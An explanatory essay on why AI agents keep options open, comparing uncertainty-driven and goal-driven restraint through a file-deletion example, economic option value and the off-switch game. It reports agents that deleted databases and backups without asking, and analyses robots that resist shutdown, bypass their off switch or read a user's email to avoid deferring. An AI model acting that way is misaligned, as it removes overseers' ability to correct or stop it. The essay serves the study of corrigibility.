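# Why an AI agent keeps its options open: uncertainty versus pursuit of a fixed goal

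## Two reasons for keeping options open

Preserving options means choosing actions that keep more futures reachable. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task by choosing its own steps, preserves options when it keeps a file it could have deleted, and would do so on a larger scale by resisting shutdown. An agent might behave this way for two quite different reasons. It may not know enough yet, and so wait because it expects to learn something relevant to the choice. Or it may already have a goal, and keeping many options open puts it in the best position to reach that goal.

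The two reasons can look much alike in practice. For example, a company tells an agent to free 50 gigabytes on a nearly full server. The agent empties the caches, compresses old logs and removes installers that nobody has opened for years, which frees 38 gigabytes. The largest remaining item is a folder named backup_2023. Deleting it would free enough space to meet the target, but the agent leaves it alone and reports that it fell short.

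The agent may not know whether the folder holds the only copy of something, or whether the person who gave the instruction would count it as clutter. Deletion is final, but waiting uses only a little disk space, and an answer may arrive in the meantime. This is uncertainty-driven option preservation, in which the agent keeps options open because it expects to learn something about the world or its own objective that will affect which option is best.

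Or perhaps the agent also has to move the company's old records to a new server next week, and those records are in the folder. The agent keeps the folder because its plan requires it, and has no uncertainty about the folder to resolve. This is goal-driven option preservation, in which the agent takes an option-rich action because that action is the best way to reach a goal it already has. Nobody could tell from the server's log which reason the agent had.

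Present-day agents may show restraint simply because they are following rules, rather than for either of these reasons. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints instructions that require the user's confirmation before an agent deletes files. They also tell the agent to investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them, since these may be the user's work in progress. But the rule exists because whoever wrote it expected that the agent would often not know what it was looking at.

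Many agents show no restraint. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Deletion accounted for 39% of the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports that showed whether users could recover their data, 40% involved losses they could not undo. People report disasters more often than successes, so the figures are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays the account of Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, whose agent was doing a routine task when it deleted the company's database and then the backups without asking anyone. In the accident reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Anthropic's model had correctly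 marked the home directory as dangerous to delete, but a clean-up step that reused a variable name deleted it anyway. Because this deletion was a mistake, it doesn't show what the agent was uncertain about or what goal it was pursuing. The two explanations, uncertainty and pursuit of a fixed goal, concern restraint that an agent chooses.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of the formal work on both explanations uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a new situation and a number called the reward. The agent tries to accumulate reward over time. A state is a description of the situation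 at one moment. For the crowded server, it would list every file and the space still free. The actions would include deleting, compressing or moving a file, asking the user a question, and stopping.

A reward function formally represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. Suppose it assigns 1 to every state with 50 gigabytes free and 0 to all others. An agent with that reward function values only free space, so it will delete the backup if that is necessary to reach the target. If the function also adds 5 for every state in which the company can still restore its 2023 accounts, the agent will keep the backup.

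A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy yields the highest possible expected reward for a given reward function, where "expected" means averaged over chance outcomes. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Its defining assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. So if the user's request last week to keep the folder still matters, the state has to include that request.

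Later rewards usually count for less. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ^*t* times its size. A reward of 10 that is twenty steps away counts for about 1.2 when γ is 0.9 and about 8.2 when γ is 0.99. Discounting matters here because keeping an option open usually means giving something up now for a benefit that comes later, if at all. An agent that discounts steeply has little reason to keep a backup for next month under either explanation.

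Some actions are irreversible. The extreme case is entering a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a state in which every action leads straight back to the same state, and researchers often use it to model shutdown. Deleting the backup is less extreme because the server keeps running and the agent can still do many other things, but no sequence of actions can bring the folder back. In this literature, an agent's "options" are roughly the different paths through the states that it can still follow from its current state.

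In a plain MDP, an agent has little reason to keep its options open except to pursue its goal. Lecture slides from Tulane University describe the environment as fully observable, so the agent always knows which state it is in. An optimal policy is optimal for one particular reward function, and the agent has nothing left to learn about that function. It is uncertain only about the outcomes of chance events. To represent an agent that holds back because it does not know what the folder contains, or what the user wants, the model needs a hidden fact that the agent may later discover.

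### Instrumental convergence

The goal-driven explanation has a long history in writing about AI risk. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His recurring example, set out in the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it scores actions that allow shutdown very low and will act to prevent them. It does this without fearing death or valuing survival for its own sake. The robot will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal.

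Omohundro later reduced the case for self-protection to a single conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. The argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out whatever else the robot's goal may include and how large the downsides of staying on would be.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the general claim its usual name and wording. According to its instrumental convergence thesis, attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means. Bostrom discussed five candidates: self-preservation, protecting one's present goals from alteration, improving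 one's own reasoning, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He observed that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although doing so averts trouble that would interfere with many other aims. Likewise, an agent can keep the backup because of next week's job without having a drive to keep it.

Bostrom does not list keeping options open separately among his five convergent instrumental goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, includes it among other proposed convergent means and suggests that many or all of these fall under the general heading of power. Turner and colleagues made it central to their theorems about what is optimal for most reward functions in certain environments.

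The server example shows where the regularity comes from. An agent needs the folder if its goal is to migrate the old records, prepare an audit, test whether the company can restore its systems, or compile five years of sales figures. Goals that call for deleting the folder are mostly about disk space. Someone who didn't know the agent's goal, and had no reason to think it was about space, might sensibly bet that the folder would survive. Yet the agent migrating the records has no use for the audit or the sales figures. It keeps those options open only because they depend on the same folder it needs for the migration.

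### Whose uncertainty

Uncertainty enters these arguments in more than one place, and readers can easily lose track of who is uncertain. The agent may be unsure about the world, such as whether there is another copy of the folder, or whether the archive opens or has been corrupt since it was made. These questions have factual answers that the agent could find by looking.

The agent may also be unsure about its own objective. Suppose it has established every relevant fact: the folder is the only copy, it is intact, and nobody has opened it in two years. The agent may still not know whether the user, who asked for space, would accept the loss. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction as an imperfect proxy for what the user intends, and considers it infeasible to list every constraint and expectation that would close the gap. On that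 view, any agent that takes instructions in ordinary language should have some doubt about its objective. People can be unsure of their objectives too; Bostrom remarks that they often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are.

*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should check with their users, makes nearly the same distinction. An agent may ask a question because it lacks a fact, such as which of two files named final_report.pdf the user means, or because it lacks permission, such as permission to permanently delete a file. Lacking permission is not quite the same as being uncertain about the objective, because an agent might be quite sure of the user's answer and still need to ask. But an agent can neither get permission nor learn what the user would mind losing by inspecting the disk more closely.

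An observer, such as an engineer reading the log or a theorist reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, may also be uncertain about which goal the agent has. Tarsney analyzes a "random agent", whose utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes, much like a reward function) is drawn at random, and he says the randomness expresses ignorance about an agent's final goals. The agent itself knows its goal, and Tarsney assumes it is certain that its utilities will not change. Turner and colleagues likewise write that "we may be unsure which reward function an agent will optimize", where "we" are the people doing the analysis.

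Only an agent's own uncertainty, about the world or about its objective, can influence what the agent does. An airport clerk who doesn't know where a passenger is flying can still predict that the passenger has brought a passport. The clerk's ignorance makes the prediction interesting, but it plays no part in why the passenger packed the passport. Similarly, an observer's uncertainty about an agent's goal can support a forecast that the backup will survive, but it gives the agent no reason to spare the backup. When an agent takes account of what its overseers don't know about it, it is acting on its own belief about the overseers, who are part of the world.

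The confusion is easy to fall into, partly because the same notation has two uses. A probability distribution over reward functions can represent an agent's beliefs about what it should want or an analyst's beliefs about what the agent does want.

The two reasons lead to different behavior when new information arrives. Suppose the user replies that the folder is junk and the agent should delete it. An agent that was waiting for an answer now has one and should stop holding back. Bostrom notes in a footnote that, in the standard models, information that will never affect any of an agent's decisions has no value to it. Waiting longer would therefore gain the agent nothing, and the folder would still take up disk space. The agent with the migration job also learns that the user wants the folder gone, but it still needs the records. Unless doing what the user wants is part of its goal, the reply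 changes only how hard the folder will be to keep.

Goal-driven restraint can still end, either when the migration is finished or when the agent discovers that the archive is corrupt, since that changes the best route to the goal. Uncertainty-driven restraint lasts only as long as the agent thinks it has something left to learn, and the agent can become sure of something false. If it takes the folder's age as proof that nobody wants it, it may delete the folder a day before the accountant asks for the 2023 figures.

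The difference between the two reasons matters more when the irreversible step is the agent's own shutdown. On the server, the agent's options and the user's are largely the same, but resisting shutdown protects the agent's options and reduces those of the people in charge. Nothing Omohundro's chess robot could learn would make it stop resisting. In the off-switch game, a robot leaves the switch to people because it is unsure of their preferences, so its reason to defer weakens as it becomes more certain.

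## Uncertainty about the world

In the 1970s, economists worked out why uncertainty can favor waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a tract of wild land when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the land is worth in its natural state. As Graham-Tomasi recounts in *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), they showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should place an extra value on preservation, which someone who ignores the chance to learn will leave out. Claude Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect", also in 1974.

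The argument holds even when we don't expect new information to raise our estimate of the land's value. In Graham-Tomasi's example of tropical rainforest, the mere prospect of better research into what standing forest is worth is a reason to cut less of it now, even though the forest may turn out to be worth less than people think.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the agent on the crowded server is unsure only whether the company's archive holds a second copy of backup_2023. Deleting the folder is worth 20 if there is a second copy and −12 if there isn't. The two cases are equally likely, so deleting now is worth 4 on average, while keeping the folder for good is worth 0. An agent that compared only those two choices would delete it.

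But the agent can also wait a day for a list of what the archive holds. It will then delete the folder if the list includes a copy and keep it otherwise. Half the time it gets 20 and half the time it gets 0, which averages 10. Waiting subtracts 1, leaving 9. Since 9 is more than 4, the agent should wait.

This advantage needs uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning all together. Taking away any one of them makes it better to delete at once:

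| Situation | Delete now | Wait a day |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 4 | 9 |
| No uncertainty: the agent knows there is a second copy | 20 | 19 |
| No irreversibility: the agent can restore the folder tomorrow at no loss | 10 | 9 |
| No learning: the list never comes | 4 | 3 |

People often forget about learning, but according to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision rule only when learning is also possible. The news must also be able to change the decision. If deleting the only copy were worth 2 instead of −12, the agent would delete the folder whatever the list showed, and waiting for the list would waste a day. Graham-Tomasi finds the same in a more general model, where the extra value of preservation is zero unless some possible messages would favor development and others would count against it.

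None of this requires the agent to dislike risk. Every figure in the table is a plain average, with no penalty for the chance of a bad outcome. The older concept of "option value", which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964, does depend on risk aversion, but Graham-Tomasi points out that Arrow and Fisher derived their version for a risk-neutral decision-maker. So an agent that looks cautious may just be maximizing its expected reward.

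### Two ways to measure the value of waiting

Economists commonly measure this advantage in two ways, which give different answers for the folder. One is quasi-option value, which grew out of the work of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and later Michael Hanemann. It is the gain from being able to learn before deciding, given that the agent has put off the irreversible step. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines it as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning, which for the folder is 9 − 3 = 6.

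In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck borrowed a different measure from finance, treating the chance to invest as something like a financial option. In Traeger's version, the Dixit-Pindyck value is the agent's best payoff when it can act now or learn and act later, minus its best payoff when it must act now or never. Here that is 9 − 4 = 5.

The quasi-option value compares waiting for the list with waiting without it. The Dixit-Pindyck value compares waiting for the list with deleting at once, which is what the agent would otherwise have done. Waiting without the list is worth 1 less than deleting at once, so the quasi-option value is 6 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 5. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two measures are related, and Traeger reports that the version published in 2000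 tried to show they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate corrected this in 2005 and named the difference the "pure postponement value".

If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, waiting is better, but a positive quasi-option value isn't enough to show that. Suppose the agent is already 95% sure that a second copy exists. Deleting now is worth 18.4 and waiting for the list is worth 18, so the agent should delete now, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. The quasi-option value is still 0.6, because an agent that had to wait anyway would do better with the list than without it.

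Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced a published dispute to this confusion. Their critic, Freeman, had mistaken the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative, for quasi-option value, which can't. They also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had claimed only that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, not that irreversible actions are always wrong.

Discounting can also change the decision. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting to learn the return before deciding is worth 1.5γ, where γ is again the factor that multiplies a payoff arriving one step later, so waiting is better only if γ is above two-thirds. An agent that discounts more steeply will invest at once, even though it is just as uncertain and could learn just as much by waiting.

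### Why free information doesn't hurt

The quasi-option value can't be negative because making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. I. J. Good proved this more general result in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the idea in the work of Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

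Suppose the observation has several possible results, written E₁, E₂ and so on, and the agent can choose among acts A₁, A₂ and so on. P(Eₖ) is the probability of result k, and EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of act j after that result. Good's theorem is then:

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act for all results. For each result, the best act is at least as good as any single act chosen beforehand, so the average on the left can't be lower. It is higher unless the same act is best for every result. In the folder example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 4, before subtracting any loss from waiting.

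An observation can be worth waiting for even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the archive list is right 75% of the time, whether or not there is a copy. If it shows a copy, deleting the folder is worth 12 on average, and if it doesn't, the agent keeps the folder. Following the list is therefore worth 6 on average, or 5 after subtracting 1 for the delay, so the agent should still wait. A list that is right 65% of the time would raise the average only from 4 to 4.4, so it would be worth reading if it were already available, but not worth waiting a day for. If the list were right less than 62.5% of the time, the agent would delete the folder whatever the list showed.

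The theorem has several conditions. Making the observation must take no money or time, must not cause the agent to miss other opportunities, and must not affect anything on which the success of the acts depends. The agent must maximize expected utility and expect to keep doing so after it learns the result. It must update by conditionalization, meaning that its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it has learned. The possible results must form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true.

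These conditions can fail. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography. Learning who the villain is would spoil the suspense, so the information changes the value of one of the choices. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes a person who glances at an unmarked clock whose hand has sixty possible positions, and can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 equally likely, so the person becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even and will buy a losing bet on it. If the number is even, the person becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd, so it would be better not to look. The partition condition fails here because the things the person might learn overlap.

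Ahmed and Salow also show that the theorem can fail for people who dislike variability in a way that expected-utility theory doesn't allow. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), show that it doesn't carry over to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as exact probabilities. But an agent checking an archive for a second copy comes close to meeting Good's conditions, except that checking takes time.

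### When learning favors action

Waiting helps only if the information will arrive while the agent waits. Sometimes the agent can get it only by taking the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning". Their example is oil off the coast of California, where finding out whether there is enough to sell means drilling exploratory wells. They agree with Freeman that this strengthens the case for at least some development.

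Suppose ten servers each hold a similar folder, and either all ten folders are needed or none is. The only way to find out is to delete one and see whether anything breaks. With the same payoffs as before, deleting all ten at once is worth 40 on average, while deleting one and waiting a day to decide on the other nine is worth 85, after subtracting 1 for each folder left waiting. The agent should therefore delete one folder, though this is irreversible, to learn whether to delete the rest. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to delete as well as a reason to hold back.

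Fisher and Hanemann think that having to act in order to learn is less common in environmental decisions than their critics suggest. Drilling reveals how much oil there is, but people usually learn the value of a wild plant species through research, which doesn't require them to clear its habitat. Whether an AI agent can learn by observing or only by acting likewise depends on its environment.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, had already examined when the prospect of better information leads to a more flexible choice. That prospect never makes an all-or-nothing irreversible step more attractive. It also favors flexibility in Epstein's model of a planner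 who can pave over any amount of farmland, because the planner paves less now when better information is on the way.

In Epstein's model of saving, the prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much a person saves. The person divides their wealth among three periods without knowing what return their later savings will earn, but may learn more about it before the second period. Saving more is the flexible choice because money already spent is gone. Better information gives the person a reason to save more, so that they have money to act on what they learn. But it also makes them better off in the future for any given amount saved, so they can afford to spend more now.

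Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a person as they get richer. Better information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, reduces saving if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machinery before it hires workers.

The result is compatible with Good's theorem, which shows that information can't reduce the total value of the agent's position. How much an agent keeps in reserve depends on whether information raises the value of the last unit kept. Under Epstein's general condition, better information increases the amount kept if this marginal value is a convex function of the agent's beliefs, meaning that it is higher on average when beliefs are more spread out. If the function is concave, better information reduces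 the amount kept.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the irreversibility effect is more widespread than economists had generally recognized, though it fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. An agent deciding whether to delete a folder faces the simpler, all-or-nothing case. For an agent deciding how much of its computing budget to use today, the prospect of learning more tomorrow could be a reason to use either more or less.

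### Planning over beliefs

Graham-Tomasi's model is easy to apply to an AI agent that plans several steps ahead. The state consists of the condition of the resource and the probabilities the decision-maker assigns to whatever is unknown. Actions change the resource, and the decision-maker updates the probabilities after each observation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The decision-maker looks for the plan with the highest expected discounted payoff, accounting for how both the resource and the probabilities will change. AI researchers call a problem with hidden facts a partially observable Markov decision process (MDP), and including beliefs in the state turns it into an ordinary MDP.

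For the folder, the agent starts out 50% confident that there is a second copy. If it waits, its confidence will move to either 100%, where the best action is worth 20, or 0%, where the best action is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth the average of 20 and 0, minus 1, which is 9. The agent calculates this value by ordinary expected-reward maximization, without any bonus for keeping its options open.

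Adding such a bonus would be a mistake because it would count the benefit of learning twice. Fisher and Hanemann describe the quasi-option value as a correction for an analysis that ignores future learning, and agree with Freeman that a proper analysis produces it as an output. The agent that is 95% sure of a second copy should delete, because deleting is worth 18.4 and waiting is worth 18. If its designer added the quasi-option value of 0.6 to the value of waiting, the total would be 18.6 and the agent would wait instead.

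The agent has a fixed goal and knows exactly how much it values every outcome, whereas the people in David Kreps's models of flexibility are unsure of their own future tastes. Uncertainty about the world can therefore lead an agent to keep its options open even when its goal is fixed.

With these payoffs, the agent waits only if its confidence that a second copy exists is between 5% and about 92%. Above that range, it deletes the folder even if some doubt remains. Once it knows the answer, waiting another day would reduce its payoff by 1 and gain it nothing. If it learns that there is no second copy, it still leaves the folder in place, but because its goal gives it a reason to keep the only copy, rather than because it is waiting for more information.

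## Uncertainty about the agent's own objective

A person can know everything about their options and still not know which one they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modeled such a person as picking a menu now and a single item from it later, when they know their tastes.

Suppose a woman is booking a table for next week. There is a 60% chance that she will want steak, in which case steak will be worth 10 to her and fish 2. There is a 40% chance that she will want fish, in which case fish will be worth 10 and steak nothing. A restaurant that serves only steak is then worth 6 on average, and one that serves only fish is worth 5.2. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because she can order whichever she wants on the night. In general, the value of a menu M is:

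V(M) = Σₛ P(s) maxₓ u(x, s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the person will turn out to have taste s, u(x, s) is how much someone with that taste values item x, and the maximum is over the items on the menu.

Kreps worked out which rankings of menus this formula can describe. The person must rank all menus consistently and never prefer part of a menu to the whole. If adding an item to a menu gains nothing, adding it must still gain nothing after the menu is extended. For example, if the woman would never choose soup over steak, soup adds nothing to a menu of steak, so it can't add anything to a menu of steak and fish. Someone who already knows their tastes also meets these conditions, but they value a menu exactly as much as its best item, so they would never pay extra for the restaurant that serves both.

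The formula shows only that the person chooses as if they had these beliefs. Doubling the probability of a taste and halving the utilities that go with it leaves every menu's value unchanged, so the rankings don't determine how likely the person thinks each taste is. In Kreps's model, the rankings don't determine which tastes the person has in mind either. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the person a richer set of choices, which makes the set of possible future preferences essentially unique. It also allows for people who sometimes want a shorter menu, as a dieter might. Turner and colleagues' measure of an agent's power has much the same form as Kreps's formula, though its probabilities needn't be the agent's own.

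The extra value of the longer menu depends on learning. If the woman has to order tonight, the restaurant that serves both is worth only 6, and she may as well treat steak as worth 6 and fish as worth 5.2. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that if an agent in a Markov decision process is unsure of its reward function but can't learn more about it, the agent behaves exactly as if that function were fixed at the average of those it considers possible. In their game, the agent can learn more from whether a person tries to switch it off.

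### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

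A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Without the human's decision, the robot can get only the larger of 0 and the average of U. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the result about free information applies here, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

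Suppose the robot is the agent on the crowded server, and the action is to delete backup_2023. The agent is unsure only whether the user would accept the loss. Deletion is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. If *p* is 0.6, deleting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the agent waits and the user decides correctly, it gets 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 6.

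So the agent waits, although nobody has programmed it to obey. If the user stops it, the agent learns that deletion would have been worth −10, so it is better off stopped by its own standard. An agent that ignored this evidence would not have this reason to leave the switch alone. If it thought the user pressed the switch at random, waiting would give it only a fraction of the value of acting.

### How reliable the human must be

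Users make mistakes, so suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. Waiting is then worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, which simplifies to 10*p* − 10*e*. At *p* = 0.6, this is 6 − 10*e*. If the user is wrong 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3 and deleting at once is worth 2, so the agent still defers.

Deleting at once is worth 20*p* − 10. When *p* is above one half, waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. In other words, the agent defers only if the user is less likely to be wrong than it is:

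| Agent's confidence (*p*) | Delete now | Wait, user never errs | Wait, user errs 10% of the time | Error rate that ends deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

A user who errs 10% of the time can stop the agent when it is 80% confident but not when it is 95% confident. If the agent were completely certain, it would bypass any user who had some chance of error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for their game, but they don't always consider it a flaw. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

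The threshold also depends on the stakes. If an unwanted deletion is worth −100 instead of −10, an agent that is 95% confident will defer unless the user errs more than about 34% of the time. The agent will also defer only if waiting loses little value. With the original stakes, if waiting for an answer subtracts 1, the same agent deletes the folder without asking, even if the user is never wrong, because waiting is worth 8.5 and deleting is worth 9.

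In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for imperfect humans, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those corrections came at random. In the first term, π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to approve the action as its value rises. The robot gains more from waiting when it is less certain and when the human's decisions follow U more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to other beliefs and other kinds of human error.

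In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait and less useful to its owner, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Too little uncertainty is also a practical risk. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates the human's preferences with a machine-learning model. It finds that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if its estimate includes some uncertainty, which a model that produces a single best guess doesn't provide.

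The robot's uncertainty also changes with experience. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the human wants. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that acts on what it has inferred does better for the human than one that follows every order. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best.

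Milli and colleagues use this to argue for some disobedience, and the argument is a good one within their model. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

### What the human knows

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. That is unlikely when the robot can read code and logs faster than any person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

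Their main example also concerns deleting files. A user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. An AI assistant has some code for deleting the files. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

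| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best the two can do is 1.75, which they get when the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is fairly safe on either system, but modern code can crash the computer. Under this policy, the user can also tell from being asked that the code is modern.

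If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it has, it could ask every time. The user would approve only the two combinations that work, and the average would rise to 2. This follows from a more general result in the paper. If the human has all the information the robot has, or the robot can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which the robot always defers. If the robot has all the information the human has, there is an optimal policy in which it never defers.

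Between these extremes, better information can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always asks. When the user sees the whole number, the best policy has the assistant ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 as deference falls. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the robot one more possible message changes its behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting. They built these games to prove that such effects are possible, and leave open whether they are common in practice. The games also last a single round, and there is no penalty for asking.

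In the original game, the agent is unsure of its objective and the user knows something the agent doesn't. The file-deletion example keeps the user's extra knowledge but removes the doubt about the objective. The assistant knows the whole payoff table and is unsure only of the version number, which is a fact about the world. It still defers when the code is modern, because the user knows the version. So an agent can defer without doubting its objective. Such doubt also isn't enough to make an agent defer, because an agent that is unsure what the user wants gains nothing by asking a user who knows no better.

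In all of these games, the robot defers because the human has useful information that the robot lacks and can't get more easily elsewhere. The human must also use that information to pursue the robot's own goal, and the games guarantee this by giving both players the same payoff. Omohundro's chess robot would defer on the same terms, to someone who switched it off only when that improved its chess. But people have other reasons for switching off a chess robot. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch game's result depends on an AI that is already trying to optimize a human's utility, and that nobody yet knows how to build one.

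### Learning without deferring

In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the robot in their game learns about its objective only from the human's use of the switch. If it has other sources of information, the robot may have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the agent on the server is 60% confident that the user would welcome the deletion, and the user errs 10% of the time. Waiting for the user's answer is worth 5. The agent can also read two years of the user's email, which would point to the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Reading the email and acting on it without asking is worth 5.7. If the email suggests that the user wants the folder deleted, the agent becomes about 98% confident, and will then defer only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. *The Veto Variable*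 (2026) concludes that deference depends on the "information architecture", meaning the robot's other sources, as well as on how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued for a stronger version of this point, known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper.

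Suppose an attempt to give an AI human preferences has gone badly wrong. The AI is certain that it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color, but it doesn't know which color that is. If people try to switch it off, it can do better by staying on, finding out the color, and then making the paperclips. Its only reason to accept being switched off is that people left to themselves would make a lot of things in the right color, and that achieves less of its goal. Its uncertainty therefore makes it want to ask people about the color, but doesn't make it willing to let them stop it.

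Uncertainty about its objective can itself give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. If the AI expects to learn its objective later, it already has a reason to make sure it is still running then, because it can't learn anything while switched off.

Russell replied that the example assumes its conclusion. The AI is certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if its designers gave zero probability to everything people actually want. An AI that started with a broad range of possibilities would gradually move toward the right one and be cautious in the meantime. If its final estimate were off by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve on their own.

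He also argued that the original result covers the choice to stay on and keep learning. Staying on is an action like any other, and it could do harm, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line. Unless the robot is sure that staying on is harmless, it should announce its plan and let the human decide.

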